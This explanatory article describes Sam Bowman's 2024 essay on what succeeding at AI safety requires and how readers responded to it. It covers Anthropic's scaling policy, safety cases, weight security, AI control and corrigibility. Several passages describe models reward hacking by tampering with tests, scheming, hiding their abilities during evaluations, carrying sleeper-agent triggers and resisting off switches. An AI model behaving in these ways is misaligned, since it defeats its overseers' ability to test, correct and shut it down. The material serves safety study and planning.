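# Sam Bowman's "The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve" (2024)

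## The author, Anthropic's safety policy and the assumptions behind the post

*The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve* is an essay by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He published it on his own website on 3 September 2024. It lists the goals he thought Anthropic, or another developer in a similar position, would have to meet for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. Bowman led a technical safety research group at the time, and he warns that this background tilts the list towards technical research and preventing catastrophes.

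The essay gives Bowman's opinion, as a research lead at Anthropic, of what the company should do, even where he writes "we". He drew heavily on discussions inside the company, in leadership meetings and over lunch, and had permission to share the result, though he credits most of the ideas to people outside it. He writes that nothing in the essay is a firm commitment by Anthropic, and that most people there would disagree with at least a few of its major points. The company's actual commitments were in a separate document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose vocabulary Bowman uses throughout.

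### From language benchmarks to AI safety

Bowman came to AI from linguistics. He has worked on neural network language models since 2012, according to the short biography *Sam Bowman* from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2016 and then joined the faculty of New York University (NYU). There he helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks that researchers used to compare models.

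AI systems mastered both benchmarks sooner than their makers had planned. Bowman told his former supervisor, Chris Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, that the team had wanted progress on GLUE to be long and gradual. Some early papers reported results on only eight of its nine tasks because the researchers considered the ninth impossible. That task was a set of puzzles in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Not long afterwards, better-trained versions of much the same systems began to solve it.

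Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that his field had overcorrected for hype and now often described current systems as weaker than they were. He sampled ten recent conference papers on the limits of pretrained language models and found that none examined a model newer than summer 2019. On one test of pronoun puzzles, BERT, a 2018 model that half of the papers studied exclusively, scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%. Bowman warned that a company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist it doesn't, even when they are right that it does harm. He also warned that people cannot prepare for abilities that experts deny.

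Bowman wrote on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that he meant the paper to introduce language researchers to concerns about AI risk. It briefly surveys reasons why advanced AI might be catastrophic: developers could become too powerful for anyone to hold to account, systems could learn the wrong objectives, they could seek power as a means to almost any objective, and people might be unable to spot the danger in a model they cannot interpret. Bowman thought none of these arguments was conclusive, but he knew of no straightforward refutation and thought that was enough to justify serious work. He later treated the premises of *The Checklist* in much the same way.

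Bowman began a long research leave from NYU in summer 2022 and spent most of it leading a group at Anthropic. He also founded the NYU Alignment Research Group and led it until 2024. In a post on NYU's website about the new group, he described two possible responses to the danger from powerful AI. People could stop all research worldwide that might lead to it, or they could make sure that whoever builds it does so responsibly. He preferred the second because a worldwide halt would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance and would give up much of the good that AI could do. *The Checklist* is a plan for the second response, and it assumes that a safety-minded company should be among the builders.

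His first large safety project with Anthropic appeared that November. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. No system was yet better than its supervisors at all tasks, so the team built a small imitation of the problem. They chose questions that were too hard for ordinary people and for their model, but not for specialists, and asked ordinary people to answer them with the model's unreliable help. On exam questions from many subjects, people alone got 57% right, the best version of the model alone got 66%, and people using the model got 75%. On questions about a long story, with five minutes to answer, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

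The result was encouraging, but the experiment was small and its conditions were easy. Each task had four participants, after the team set aside one unusually strong participant from each group of five. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A real supervisor of superhuman AI would not have the right answers. Some participants still accepted false claims that the model made confidently, and Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not strong enough for high-stakes use. Two years later Bowman called scalable oversight the central pillar of alignment work for the first human-level systems.

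### The Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2024

Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, and that version was still in force when Bowman published the post. Version 2.0 (Anthropic, 2024) took effect six weeks later, on 15 October 2024.

The first version of the RSP dealt only with catastrophes that an AI model causes directly and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic named two sources: people who misuse a model, for instance to make weapons, and models that act on their own against their makers' intentions. It promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to match its safeguards to what it found, using tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If Anthropic's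 ability to build a model outpaced its ability to protect the world from it, the company would pause training, delay release, or both. Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's support for such policies.

Anthropic's tests had a margin of safety. The company committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It aimed to set each test's warning threshold low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that just missed the threshold could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still fall short of the dangerous level.

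When an alarm went off, Anthropic would check whether it already had the next level's security in place. If it did, it could activate those measures and continue. If not, it would stop training and investigate. If the alarm was false, the company would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the alarm was correct, it would not resume training until the safeguards existed. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would also lock down access to it immediately and consider deleting it.

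Anthropic could also change the rules with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had the power to elect board members. The company reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened catastrophe.

Only two of the four levels that matter for *The Checklist* had firm definitions.

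| Level | Models that call for it | Protection against theft | Status in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable, or too close to what a search engine offers, to raise the risk of catastrophe | Against opportunistic attackers | Defined; Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model here |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to copy themselves and survive unaided | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed, states only at significant expense | Defined |
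| ASL-4 | AI as the main source of national security risk in some major area, models that could spread in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop them, or models that would greatly help a malicious AI programme | Prohibitively costly even for states | An early guess |
| ASL-5 | Possibly systems able to hold out against concerted human resistance, or to automate all of science | None stated | Undefined |

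The ASL-3 tests for autonomy show how concrete the defined part was. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a program that would spread by itself to badly secured machines on a test network. In another, it had to retrain a public language model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday and otherwise behave normally. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks triggered a warning.

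Much of the policy concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic estimated that this retraining would almost certainly cost less than 1% as much as the original training. It therefore rated models by what they could do, whether or not they would normally refuse.

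Anthropic's security measures drew on a then-forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research institute, and others, which RAND published in May 2024. The report's scale, from SL1 to SL5, rates developers by the kind of attacker they can keep from stealing their models' weights. SL1 means protection against amateurs, SL2 against professionals who take an easy opportunity, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 against the routine operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. These levels are easy to confuse with Anthropic's ASLs, but they rate only security against theft, whereas ASLs also cover how a company tests, monitors and releases a model.

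Much of Bowman's plan concerns levels that Anthropic had not yet defined, so he had to go beyond this document. He takes ASL-4 to mean, roughly, near-human autonomy and a plausible risk of catastrophic misuse, and he uses ASL-5 for models well beyond human ability. He also expects fixed tests to be replaced at ASL-4 by a safety case, which he describes as a report giving evidence that a system is safe under some circumstances. The developer could no longer specify in detail beforehand which tests a safe model must pass, and would have to argue from whatever evidence it had. Anthropic had suggested something similar in the 2023 policy, where it guessed that ASL-4 would require an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures.

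### Seven assumptions

Bowman's central term is transformative AI (TAI), which he defines as AI that could replace a human in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. He notes that some people call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he avoids that term because others use it only for systems far above human level. He calls the first systems at roughly human level "early TAI".

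He then lists what he is assuming:

1. Broadly human-level AI, or TAI, is possible.
2. It is not a ceiling. Substantially superhuman systems could affect the world even more.
3. If TAI is possible, it will probably arrive this decade, in a world whose business, politics and culture are not wildly different from today's.
4. TAI could greatly speed up AI research, so that substantially superhuman systems might follow within a few months or years.
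5. Careless deployment of powerful AI could be extraordinarily destructive, for instance through weapons or by upsetting the balance of power in cybersecurity or surveillance.
6. Many such systems will be able to pursue large real-world goals for long stretches, more or less on their own, which makes the other dangers worse.
7. Alignment, in the narrow sense of a developer being able to steer its systems with confidence, takes real effort and gets harder as systems grow more powerful.

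Bowman thinks each of these claims is plausible enough to take seriously when making plans, though he does not argue for them or call any of them certain. Plausibility is a low standard, but it is reasonable for a plan of this kind because a company that waited until it was sure of the third assumption would have no time left to prepare.

Between 2021 and 2024, Bowman came to expect powerful AI sooner, although the milestones he described were not quite the same. In 2021 he wrote of upheavals that might come "over many years or decades". When he announced the NYU group, he found it plausible that another decade or so of progress at the current rate would bring human-like performance in most language use, reasoning and planning. By September 2024 he was planning for AI that could replace any remote worker before about 2030.

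Some of the assumptions matter more than others. If TAI came ten years later than Bowman assumes, a developer that had followed his advice would have prepared early and wasted some money. An error in the fourth assumption could be far more serious. Bowman counts on human-level AI to do much of the research that will make superhuman AI safe, and that research has to happen in the gap between the two. He puts the gap at "months or years," which is a wide range for something so important. Several years would give researchers time to check the AI's work and correct mistakes, but a few months might not be enough to find out that the work was wrong.

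In the second half of the third assumption, Bowman expects the world to look much as it does now, so he pictures private companies still making most of the decisions and competing for customers. This is why his first goal for Anthropic is to stay close to the front of the field.

### Three chapters

Bowman sorts his goals into three periods, which he calls chapters, according to what the developer's best models can do. The first, "Preparation", was under way when he wrote. In this period, models fall short of TAI and need the protections of ASL-2, ASL-3 or perhaps early ASL-4. He expects people to do most of their work in this chapter, much of it on dangers that have not fully appeared, and he warns that the situation is probably more urgent than it looks.

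In the second chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", the best models begin to qualify as TAI and are clearly at ASL-4. Their effect on the world is immense and mostly good. People can still roughly follow how the models get their results, and are seldom surprised by any single action. AI greatly speeds up research on both safety and capabilities, but it has not yet set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. Bowman thinks this period will probably begin gradually and ambiguously, but it could end abruptly if an intelligence explosion begins. A developer in the second chapter should therefore be more prepared for the third than seems necessary at the time.

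In the third chapter, "Life after TAI", models are broadly superhuman, need ASL-5 protections and act faster than people can keep up with, sometimes in ways people struggle to understand. Bowman thinks that if adequate safeguards exist at this stage, it is probably only because AI did a great deal of safety research in the second chapter. A developer that has not solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from a major error. He gives no checklist for this chapter because he hopes governments and other institutions will have taken over the largest decisions.

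Bowman pairs each stage of ability with a level of risk, matching the first TAI with ASL-4 and the first substantially superhuman models with ASL-5. He admits that ability and risk need not rise together, because an ASL describes how much protection a model needs rather than how capable it is. Anthropic noted in its 2023 policy that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2, with no change in its abilities, if the world's defences against biological or cyber attack improved. A model could also be dangerously good at helping to make weapons long before it could do every remote job. Bowman therefore takes his list of goals more seriously than its division into chapters.

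## What the post says a developer must do

*The Checklist* contains 19 goals for the first chapter, six for the second and none for the third. The goals overlap, and Bowman includes some only because they help with others. The first three goals concern the AI systems themselves and set a minimum for how useful and how safe early TAI must be. Much of the rest of the first chapter is about proving to outsiders that the developer has met that minimum, and holding the developer accountable if it hasn't.

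### Useful systems that do no serious harm

Bowman calls staying near the front of the field "perhaps our top priority" for the first chapter, subject to safety rules that could be very demanding. He thinks safety research depends on access to the most advanced technology, so a company that runs short of computing power, bungles a big training run or misses an important change in methods would lose most of its chance to contribute. He also wants research infrastructure that can adapt quickly. Around the time early TAI arrives, the company will be growing fast and giving more of its work to models, but it probably won't trust them to change its code and systems freely, so engineers' time will still limit how fast it can move.

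The next goal is to "largely" solve alignment fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The developer should be able to get a lot of research out of systems at or somewhat above human-expert level without anything going badly wrong. Bowman accepts some remaining risk because nobody will be trusting these systems with the highest-stakes decisions yet, and people are fairly likely to catch misbehaviour before it turns into a global catastrophe.

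A developer could align only a research assistant for use inside the company, with experts watching it closely. Bowman thinks this might work but would leave the company in "a very delicate situation". It would have an immensely valuable system that it could not release, because no company has enough experts to watch over every customer. The public would go without the benefits, and the company might not survive as a business. He therefore wants methods that are efficient and general enough for a broad release soon after TAI becomes possible. A product for everyone needs better alignment than a supervised assistant, so commercial pressure raises the safety standard, but it also gives the company a reason to release quickly.

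Bowman considers scalable oversight central to this work, and within it he gives priority to training trustworthy agents that carry out long, open-ended tasks. One obstacle is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its trainers wanted, for instance by tampering with the tests that grade its code. Another is that people have limited attention. Bowman also lists scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and pretends to cooperate, but he considered it a smaller problem for the time being.

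Bowman's third goal is a set of safeguards outside the model that would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. If alignment were perfect, a developer could simply ask its models to be harmless and explain what that means, but Bowman doesn't expect perfection. The safeguards include automated monitoring, human spot checks and automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. Researchers would also build small, deliberately misaligned systems to test whether they could get past the safeguards.

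Bowman thinks this work may matter as much as alignment research in the first chapter, largely because progress is easier to measure. Researchers can count how often a hostile test model gets past a monitor, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a model's intentions are good. The monitors still have to catch almost everything harmful without raising too many false alarms, and attackers will look for inputs that fool them. Some dangers also show up only across many conversations. For example, a person could split a weapons project into innocent-looking questions and ask them from several accounts.

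### A safety policy that a sceptic could run

Bowman wants the RSP to organise safety work inside Anthropic and to influence other companies. If Anthropic stays near the frontier while being demonstrably safe, rivals will find it harder to argue that such safety is impossible or too expensive. He describes four ways to get the policy wrong:

- If it is too lax, the company takes unacceptable risks.
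- If it is too strict, it forces a pause that the danger doesn't justify, which costs a great deal and damages the company's credibility.
- If it is too vague, outsiders have little reason to trust it and other companies can't learn much from it.
- If it is too detailed too early, the company commits itself to expensive busywork on the wrong problems.

The last two are hard to avoid together, because avoiding vagueness requires detail, and people who write the details before they have seen the danger will probably get some of them wrong.

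He also proposes the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and publicly dismissed fears of AI catastrophe. In the test, another leading developer adopts the RSP as binding policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, that company should still behave safely, or at least fail visibly enough that everyone can hold it responsible. Bowman compares this to cybersecurity standards, which give a company some real protection even if its managers never expect an attack.

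The 2023 policy shows how demanding this test is. It let Anthropic judge whether an alarm was false, so a sceptic in the same position could dismiss every alarm. But each dismissal would require amending the policy, and Anthropic had promised to record all amendments in the published document. The policy might therefore have failed the first half of the LeCun Test and passed the second.

Bowman thinks the hardest part of writing an RSP is predicting which risks belong in it. He is unsure whether the main danger before AI becomes broadly superhuman will come from misuse, misaligned models or less direct routes, such as research with both civilian and military uses.

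For the same reason, Bowman asks for better forecasts of when each danger will appear and when each safeguard could be ready. He admits that the safety margin in Anthropic's tests was guesswork. Good forecasts could give it a better basis and sometimes make it smaller. He also wants the company to have strong tests for each safety level by the time it reaches the level below. ASL-4 and ASL-5 protections could be extremely expensive and slow to put in place, so a false alarm would waste money and time, while a late alarm would be dangerous. When a model triggers a test, the evidence should be clear enough to convince outsiders that the model, and probably others like it, needs more protection.

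### Safety cases instead of fixed tests

Bowman expects the company to set only general criteria for approving safety cases when they replace fixed tests at ASL-4. One reason for the change, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), is that very specific promises may turn out to be the wrong ones, because people understand future systems poorly and safeguards are changing quickly.

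Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A developer who writes one must argue that the system is safe enough, and proof that the developer followed the usual procedures isn't sufficient. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants a near-human model to write and run code inside the company.

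- **Scope:** The case covers internal use only, with an automated monitor checking every action. The developer must write a new case if it retrains the model with more than 10% of the computing power of the original training.
- **Objective:** The chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year.
- **Arguments:** The model has no hidden intention to sabotage the company's work. If it did, the monitor would catch it before it could do serious harm.
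- **Evidence:** Researchers have examined the model's internal workings for signs of deception, and experts playing the part of a hostile model have failed to get past the monitor.

The 10% limit and the risk threshold come from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which relies on the simpler argument that the model can't cause a catastrophe. A developer can't use that argument at ASL-4, where models are dangerous by definition. It also can't observe a one-in-ten-million risk directly, so the assessment depends entirely on the quality of the arguments and evidence.

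Three of Bowman's goals are meant to supply that evidence. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's long-term hope was, roughly, to prove that a model has some property, such as never deceiving its users. Bowman thinks a major success that fell short of such a proof could still give a safety case some of its most trustworthy evidence.

Another goal is evidence of robustness, meaning that neither the model nor its monitors will fail in surprising ways on rare but important inputs. Bowman expects most of this evidence to come from expert stress tests and automated attacks, unless interpretability succeeds almost completely.

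The third is basic science to fill the remaining gaps. Researchers could give small models a dangerous trait on purpose and measure how it changes in larger ones, or set traps in which a model believes it can misbehave unseen. They could also try to remove a dangerous ability from a model altogether. Bowman wants this work to be opportunistic, with small projects that address gaps in a draft safety case as they appear.

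This evidence would show little if the model recognised the tests and behaved well only during them. Bowman therefore asks for a second kind of safety case, about evaluation integrity, to show that the tests reliably find the dangers they are meant to find. Anthropic had already warned in 2023 that a misaligned ASL-4 model might know enough to hide its abilities.

Bowman suggests keeping a few detailed draft safety cases inside the company and updating them often. Managers would then favour research likely to end up in one of them. This partly anticipates a criticism by Feakins and colleagues, who found that work on AI safety cases concentrates too much on the moment of release. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights without crashes are only part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. Bowman's drafts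 would influence research long before release, although he says little about how they should affect model training.

Nobody yet knew how to write a convincing case of this kind. Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, presents sketches that rely on interpretability, outside controls and an analysis of the model's incentives. Grosse concedes that none of the three fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

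### Protecting weights and ideas

Bowman asks for ASL-3 security before the first release that carries a real risk of catastrophe, because theft of the weights would defeat the safeguards outside the model. He considers this level close to ordinary good practice in the industry. For early TAI he wants ASL-4 security, which should stop everyone except the most sophisticated state attackers. He describes ASL-4 as roughly the most that Anthropic could do without seriously disrupting its research and products. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had guessed that ASL-4 would take new security research and several years of planning. Anthropic must also be able to prove to third parties that it has met each standard.

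The second chapter requires stronger security than the first. Bowman expects the weights of TAI systems to become some of the most sought-after resources in history, and ASL-5 security would have to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states. The measures would probably include air gaps (keeping computers physically disconnected from outside networks) and would make most researchers' jobs much harder. These restrictions would coincide with the most urgent safety research, and Bowman does not say how a company should manage both.

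Bowman also wanted developers to protect the discoveries that put them ahead of public knowledge. This may be harder than protecting weights, because an employee can't memorise a model's weights but can remember a discovery that fits into a few sentences and take it to the next job. He was unsure how much this would matter in the first chapter but expected it to become important in the second, and he recommended starting early, if only for practice.

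Later research supports Bowman's view that algorithmic insights are hard to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report based partly on a workshop with 20 experts, identified 44 ways in which such ideas could leak. The ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company can't secure them all in one place. The most valuable ones are not necessarily the hardest to steal. Participants thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The main defence is to let few people know the whole of a secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can improve their protection considerably, but expect the strictest levels to interfere with daily work even more than equivalent protection for model weights.

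### People who check the work

Bowman organises responsibility for safety into three lines of defence. The first is the safety research teams, who in principle could get everything right by themselves. The second is Anthropic's Compliance team, which handles security, and its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which handles other technical safeguards. These teams look for mistakes in the company's important safety claims and must approve any major decision that the rules leave to judgement. Bowman thinks the stress-testers' main difficulty is knowing the research well enough to criticise it without having done so much of it that they can't judge it fairly.

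The board is the third line of defence, with support from the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners. It has the final say on decisions such as releasing a new frontier model. In the usual version of the scheme, which is common in banking, the third line is an internal audit department that reports to the board and gives directors an independent account of what the rest of the company is doing (Schuett 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*). In Bowman's version the directors supply the independent view themselves, so they depend heavily on outside experts for information. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether three lines of defence reduce risk, even though most large companies use them.

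Bowman expected Anthropic's board to make reasonable decisions, but other people would need grounds to trust them. He thought the obvious solution was for the company to commit to the judgement of independent organisations, possibly including government bodies, once they had enough technical skill. Without this, he found it hard to see how the RSP could pass the LeCun Test. He wanted several such organisations, so widely respected that a developer who avoided them all would look suspicious. He called this the most urgent safety issue that Anthropic could not address directly, because organisations that judge AI companies must not depend on them.

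### Preparing for things to go wrong

A safety policy that could require a pause is useful only if the company can survive one. Bowman warns that Anthropic might have to stop developing and releasing new frontier models without knowing when it could resume, and that in the worst case the company might not survive. Financial and strategic planning could let the company recover from a pause that would otherwise destroy it, and technical preparation would let it withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could pause training.

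The developer must also help outsiders understand why the danger is real. When a risk starts to appear in actual models, Bowman wants researchers to turn it into a simple, rigorous demonstration that policymakers can follow. One of his examples is Anthropic's Sleeper Agents work, in which researchers trained models to misbehave when given a particular cue and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

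Even a careful company can't control what other developers release, so Bowman wants Anthropic to help governments and others strengthen society's defences, for instance by improving the cybersecurity of power grids and other critical infrastructure. This includes preparing for disruption from beneficial AI, such as upheaval in the labour market. He thinks a company lacks the expertise, authority and legitimacy to settle such matters alone, so its job is to inform and support the people who should decide them.

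The last goal of the first chapter is about the welfare of AI systems. Bowman expects future systems to have lasting plans, relationships with people and at least the appearance of preferences and emotions. He considered the issue less pressing in 2024 than most of his other goals, but so confusing that a company that put it off would probably never find a defensible position. He proposes a small programme that draws on several ethical views, takes easy steps that seem clearly good and cautiously tries out formal policies. In the second chapter, AI welfare becomes a major priority because companies will be running enormous numbers of systems whose consciousness nobody can confidently rule out. Bowman says the measures should match the scale of the problem without undermining safety or making the developer uncompetitive.

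### From mostly solved to fully solved

The arrival of TAI would also change how a developer tests and releases its models. In the first chapter, it can test a model, leave a margin for error and continue for a while. Bowman doubts that any margin will last once AI is speeding up research. Every significant advance, including those that users discover, would need an assessment, and many would need new tests, so testing must be fast and mostly automatic. Models will also be able to plan without writing out their reasoning, which could help them manipulate any test they recognise.

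Bowman still wants the developer to release these potentially very dangerous systems. If the developer has good reason to be very confident in its safeguards, it should offer the systems to the public. If it is less sure, it can limit access to carefully vetted partners or monitor use more strictly. Bowman especially wants tools that help people and institutions make difficult decisions, for instance by improving forecasts or helping opponents reach agreement, because good decisions will be needed most at this point.

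The most demanding goal in *The Checklist* is to work out, before the second chapter ends, how to align a substantially superhuman AI. Bowman writes that the developer must have "fully, perfectly" solved either the core problems of alignment or a related problem that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. He accepted imperfect alignment in early TAI because people would probably notice a failure in time, but a misaligned superhuman system might defeat the developer's safeguards before anyone could respond.

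His example of a related problem is corrigibility. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the standard definition by Soares and others, in which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) divides this into five conditions: the system shuts down when asked, has no incentive to prevent a shutdown, has no incentive to cause one, builds only AIs that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its normal job. Corrigibility is attractive because developers could correct a system whose values turned out to be wrong, so they would not have to specify all of human morality.

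Bowman calls this "almost as difficult" as alignment. For example, suppose a company tells an AI to maximise profits and gives it an off switch. The AI will earn nothing once it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers reward it for being switched off, it may prefer the reward and press the switch itself. To remove both incentives, they have to make staying on and being switched off exactly equally attractive in every situation the AI might meet. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes this balance as nearly impossible to achieve. It also warns that a system with other goals will look for loopholes in any duty to accept correction. Designers therefore still face the alignment problem, because they must specify that duty precisely and train the system to follow it.

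Automated researchers would do most of the work on this goal, so people would have to understand enough of it to judge its progress confidently for themselves. The plan therefore relies on imperfectly aligned systems to help produce a perfect solution, and on people to notice if those systems fail.

If the developer still has major decisions to make in the third chapter, its main task is to help pass them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well. Bowman adds that some of those institutions may not exist yet.

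## How readers received the plan

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reposted *The Checklist* there and on the Alignment Forum with Bowman's permission. He warned readers that Bowman would be travelling and might not have time to answer comments. Other readers wrote most of the replies to critics, so the discussion gives a fuller picture of the objections than of how Bowman would have answered them.

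Even critics of the plan were glad that Bowman had published it. A commenter called Akash thought it much better than Anthropic's official statements, because Bowman did not play down the danger and admitted that a pause might be ruinous. Another, aysja, was pleased that the document was clear enough to disagree with. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, also applauded Bowman for writing it but was more worried after reading it, because it suggested that AI developers weren't thinking seriously about some of the main risks. A later reviewer on the Alignment Forum still returned to the post when thinking about strategy, partly because public relations had shaped it less than most writing from AI companies.

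### Security for the first human-level systems

The most detailed criticism came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned. He thought Bowman's security goals came too late. His argument has four steps:

1. Early TAI can do the work of AI researchers, so it could make the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive.
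2. Anyone who steals such a system gets the same advantage, so the most powerful states will try very hard to steal it.
3. Bowman asks only for ASL-4 security for early TAI. Greenblatt takes this to mean roughly SL4 on RAND's scale, which covers a state's routine operations but not its top-priority ones.
4. The states with the strongest reason to attack could therefore succeed.

The first step mostly follows from Bowman's definition of TAI. Greenblatt would have expected an even larger speed-up, of ten or perhaps thirty times. Bowman seems to expect less because the company would still keep its models from changing its code freely. Greenblatt doubted that a company would tolerate this restriction for long. He also thought that if powerful AI came soon, there was about a 40% chance that progress in algorithms would slow enough to make extra research labour matter less. Bowman accepts the second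 step outright.

In the third step, Greenblatt misreads Bowman as leaving the strongest security until models are broadly superhuman. Bowman makes ASL-5 security a goal of his second chapter, when models are still near human level. He still leaves a gap, because he sets no deadline within that chapter. It opens with the first TAI systems, which have only ASL-4 protection, and the company might need months or years to reach ASL-5. After a single theft during that time, the thieves would keep the weights however much the developer improved its security.

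Greenblatt wanted SL5 security by the time AI was greatly speeding up research, and something stronger within about a year. He thought a competent company could do this even at short notice if it accepted very large sacrifices. The simplest method is an air gap, but this would prevent the company from offering the model to customers over the internet, which conflicts with Bowman's wish for a broad early release. Greenblatt expected commercial use to shrink anyway once national security was at stake.

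Other safety researchers set the minimum lower. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) for SL4 "or higher" once AI can replace a top researcher, which is close to what Bowman asks for. But Hobbhahn also assumed that the US government would help protect the project and that the public would have no access to the best models. A company with customers all over the world would give attackers more ways in.

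### The missing middle

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, compared the plan to the gnomes' business plan in the cartoon *South Park*, in which the second step is a row of question marks and the third is profit. Bowman's second step is to have AI systems do the safety research, and Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how they would solve alignment or why completing the list would be enough. He still thought the world would be much better off if a developer carried out the whole list, and he loved the LeCun Test.

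One commenter found the joke unfair, because researchers had already built early versions of the second step. These included Sakana's automated "AI scientist", a project that used language models to discover new training methods, and an AI agent that ran interpretability experiments. Another commenter replied that these examples didn't resolve much of the disagreement, because people who doubt automated alignment research mostly accept that it can work on today's systems. They worry that present methods will fail on much more capable ones, perhaps quite suddenly, and success on a small model can't rule that out.

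Greenblatt thought interpretability, one of Bowman's main hopes, had less than a 10% chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods, and less than a 20% chance of cutting it threefold. These were personal estimates that he had not calculated. He had more hope for control, the approach behind Bowman's goal of safeguards outside the model, and thought it could cut risk more than tenfold. He also wanted the plan to include experiments on deliberately misaligned models and various less proven methods. Even then, he doubted that a developer could get the risk of takeover, escape or serious sabotage below 0.5% for the whole ASL-4 period.

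His larger disagreement was about where the plan should end. Bowman wants alignment or corrigibility fully solved before the step to substantially superhuman AI. Greenblatt would aim first for AI about as capable as the best human experts, and would put off anything far beyond it:

- At first, developers use these systems under strict control, without trusting them.
- Researchers then rule out serious misalignment, and go on testing until people can justifiably rely on the systems' judgement, even on questions that people can't check.
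- The trusted systems then get more than three years to work out what to do next. They might recommend a longer delay, or a completely different way of building AI.

Greenblatt expected the whole dangerous period to last five to ten years. He preferred this goal because people can still roughly follow what a human-level system is doing, whereas he thought much smarter systems would be far more likely to deceive their developers. When another commenter asked how he would align even the human-level systems, he said he had no amazing proposals and that the main plan was to do a huge amount of research with AI's help. His plan therefore also has a missing step, though that step is easier than perfectly aligning a superhuman system.

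Delaying also depends on stopping everyone else in the meantime. A commenter called RobertM described the opposing argument for racing, without endorsing it. In that argument, if one company can build transformative AI, others will soon have it too, and at least one of them may carelessly hand its research to a misaligned system. If human-level AI isn't powerful enough to prevent this, the careful company has to build superhuman AI first.

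Greenblatt replied that the US government and its allies could enforce a limit, and that human-level AI would help them. The AI could make data centres easier to monitor, and demonstrations of its dangers could persuade governments to accept the burden. He thought a company that tried to stop its rivals without government help would have to commit massive crimes. RobertM doubted that the US government was able or willing to enforce a worldwide ban, and saw no reason for that to change within five years. Bowman's plan also needs capable governments, but it gives them more time to prepare and does not require them to halt development everywhere.

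In January 2025 Hobbhahn judged lists such as Bowman's insufficient for what was at stake, though he recognised their writers had never meant them as full plans. He thought AI might replace a top researcher by 2027 and that companies should publish detailed plans for outsiders to criticise. At a minimum, he wanted companies to secure their models' weights and ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research was not scheming successfully. Bowman had treated scheming as a less important problem for the time being. Hobbhahn wanted companies to keep models' written reasoning readable and monitor it closely, even if keeping it readable doubled the cost of ordinary uses. If the reasoning became unreadable, they should rely mainly on control. He said his own suggestions were nowhere near sufficient either.

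### Why stay at the frontier?

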